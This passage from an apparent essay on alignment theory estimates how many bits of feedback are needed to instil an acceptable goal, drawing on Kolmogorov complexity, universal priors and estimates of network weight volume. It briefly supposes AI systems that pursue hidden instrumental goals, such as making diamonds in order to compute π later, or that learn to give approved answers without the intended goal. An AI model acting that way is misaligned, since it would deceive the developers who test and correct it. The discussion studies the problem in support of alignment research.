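| One acceptable goal among 2^20 equally likely ones | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| 1,024 acceptable goals among the same 2^20 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| One chance in eight that a goal is acceptable | 3 | 3 | 6 |
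| One chance in 2^1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 1.9 million |

The last two columns are minimums, and a simple procedure will need more comparisons. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no questions identify the goal and that developers ask each one seven times and take the majority answer. This takes 140 comparisons instead of 38 and gets all 20 answers right about 95% of the time. The difference arises partly because the method is inefficient and partly because no finite number of noisy answers can give certainty. If the learner may miss the single goal one time in ten, the minimum falls from 38 to about 33.

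These calculations assume that every comparison distinguishes between some of the remaining goals. If an acceptable goal and an unacceptable one lead to the same answer to every question developers ask, even a million comparisons won't change the relative odds of the two. For example, one AI might make diamonds because it values diamonds, and another might make them so that it can calculate π later. Developers then lack questions that would distinguish the two goals, which can happen even when specifying the acceptable set takes only 3 bits.

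If 10% of the answers are wrong, 100,000 comparisons carry at most about 53,100 bits. That is certainly too few if the learner's prior probability for the acceptable set is below 2^−53,100, but otherwise it may be enough. A Kolmogorov complexity of a million bits is evidence that the comparisons carry too little information only if that prior is about as small as 2^−1,000,000.

Marklund and colleagues' figure of millions of bits doesn't have this problem, since both sides of their inequality are Shannon quantities. But a prior in which knowing someone's view of one outcome helps predict their view of the next would require fewer bits.

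### A prior over programs

One prior makes the bits needed equal to a Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi call it the universal distribution, and it gives each object x the weight

$$\mathbf m(x)=2^{-K(x)}.$$

A prior can give each candidate specification v the weight 2^−K(v), where K(v) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs v. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Under this prior, singling out v takes exactly K(v) bits. Singling out a set of acceptable candidates takes no more bits than singling out its simplest member, because the set's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. Comparing a Kolmogorov complexity with the information in labels in effect assumes a learner that starts from this prior.

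There is a good argument for the universal distribution as a general-purpose choice. If any computable distribution f gives an object a certain probability, the universal distribution gives it at least that probability divided by 2^(K(f)+c). A learner who starts from the universal distribution therefore needs at most K(f) + c more bits than one who already knew f. This difference is small when f is simple. If f is the distribution a large pretrained model has learned, the best-known limit on the difference is the size of the model, which may be hundreds of billions of bits.

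Nate Soares of MIRI objects to measuring simplicity by the shortest program alone. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, he proposes to count every program that computes a function, with shorter programs counting for more:

$$-\log_2\sum_{p\ \text{computes}\ g}2^{-|p|}.$$

Soares's measure is the surprise, in bits, of a learner who expected a random program and discovered that it computes g. Two programs of 17 bits therefore count as much as one of 16. If a single 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1, the shortest program favours 0, but the 1 has the larger total weight, 3/32 against 2/32. Soares counts all the programs because programs often contain arbitrary choices. A program that draws a room has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, and he doesn't think this choice should make the scene count as more complicated when any other would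 have worked equally well.

Soares applies the idea to physics, but it also suits goals. A program that scores possible worlds has to use some scale, but multiplying every score by ten doesn't make the goal more specific. If the prior picks a program at random, the probability of getting an acceptable goal is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that encode one.

Commenters replied that Soares's measure differs from K by at most a constant. Roughly, if 1,024 programs of the same length all work, a description can be 10 bits shorter than any of them, apart from a fixed number of bits for the method, because it doesn't have to specify which one. Soares accepted this in later edits, but pointed out that even a constant of 10 bits would let a large group of long programs outweigh the shortest one by a factor of about a thousand.

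The reply depends on the coding theorem, which is about strings. Leon Lang argues in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that the theorem probably fails for functions. Its proof requires running all programs and noting which ones print the string. A function may have infinitely many inputs, so no algorithm can check in general whether a program computes it. Lang leaves open that some other proof might work. If v is a string, as it has been in the discussion of K, the commenters are right. If a goal is a function that scores any describable world, Soares's number and the length of the shortest program might differ greatly.

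Lang also reports an argument by Cole Wyeth that a prior of this kind, over hypotheses about how a sequence arises, can change by more than a constant factor when the universal machine changes. For example, a machine could require the code for each hypothesis to appear twice in a row. It could still run everything, but the probability of a hypothesis whose only code has 1,000 bits would drop from 2^−1,000 to 2^−2,000. The probabilities that the mixture of all hypotheses assigns to sequences are more stable. They change by at most a constant factor, because other hypotheses can supply the predictions of one that loses weight.

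When we use probabilities, the dependence on a language becomes a dependence on the prior. The machine M has a one-bit program that outputs v, so the matching prior gives v a probability of one half, and a learner with that prior could need as few as two noisy comparisons. If a prior gives every acceptable goal a probability of zero, no number of labels would be enough. The invariance constant limits how much the number of bits can differ between two machines, just as it limits the difference in K.

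### Priors in the weights of a network

Developers train a neural network by starting with random weights and adjusting them, so the probability that a network with random weights already behaves in a certain way is a more realistic prior than one based on sampling random programs. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method for estimating this probability.

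"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" measures how far a trained network's weights can move in random directions before its behaviour differs from the original by more than a set cutoff. The distances in many directions give the volume of the region in which networks behave alike, weighted by how likely the starting distribution is to produce them. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the paper estimates that random weights would land in this region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits. If a sender and a receiver agree on the starting distribution, sending one of the networks in the region takes roughly this many bits.

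The true figure may be much lower. Most of the volume lies in rare directions along which the weights can move a long way, and a random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample the promising directions more often, using statistics the training algorithm already collects, and this raises the estimated volume. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, but they don't know how much it still underestimates it. Storing the model's 31 million weights directly at 16 bits each takes about 500 million bits, less than half the estimated number. Either the estimated volume is much too small, or the starting distribution is an inefficient code for trained weights.

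The figure of 1.2 billion bits also depends on the tolerance, which here allows an average divergence of up to 0.01 nats (about 0.0144 bits) between the two networks' predictions. The volume is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights, so a tolerance ten times stricter would add about 50 million bits.

Their region also leaves out distant networks that behave identically. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the behaviour. A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be ordered in 1000! ways, or about 2^8,500. Counting all of these networks, as Soares would, lowers the figure by about 8,500 bits per layer, which is negligible next to a billion bits.

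Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers. They trained one normally and gave the other an extra incentive to do badly on a set of held-out images while still doing well on its training images. The second network generalized worse, and by the end of training its region was smaller, so it took more bits to describe. The order was reversed for much of training and switched after about 30,000 steps. They see this as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize well mainly because simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights.

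Nobody has published such an estimate for human values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring a network's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs, such as maths problems. Doing the same with moral questions would estimate the probability that random weights give acceptable answers to them. That probability would include networks that give acceptable answers for reasons other than human values.

### What training favours

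Training starts from random weights, but it may reach some regions more often than their volume suggests. In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, the probability that training produces a given network depends only on the prior and on how well the network fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the volumes of separate regions determine how often training ends up in each, but other rules determine which network it reaches within a region. They also suspect that adaptive training algorithms such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, reduce the advantage that simple functions have. If so, two developers who use the same architecture and labels but different algorithms have different priors.

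Choosing an architecture and an algorithm therefore resembles choosing a reference machine, but developers have actually made this choice and can test its effects. They could train a system many times from different random starting points and count how many runs end with an acceptable goal. If 125 out of 1,000 runs do, the probability of getting an acceptable goal from these labels is about one in eight, so about 3 bits are still missing.

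Counting successful runs can only measure small numbers of missing bits. If none of the 1,000 runs succeeds, developers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, so at least about 8 bits are missing. They would expect the same result whether 12 bits or 12 million were missing. Scherlis and Belrose propose going further by estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. They think this volume would almost exactly match the probability that training produces that behaviour, but they haven't yet estimated it.

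Every run also needs a test of whether it learned an acceptable goal. If the test checks only answers, it will count runs that learned to give approved answers along with runs that learned the intended goal, and the estimate of the missing bits will be too low.
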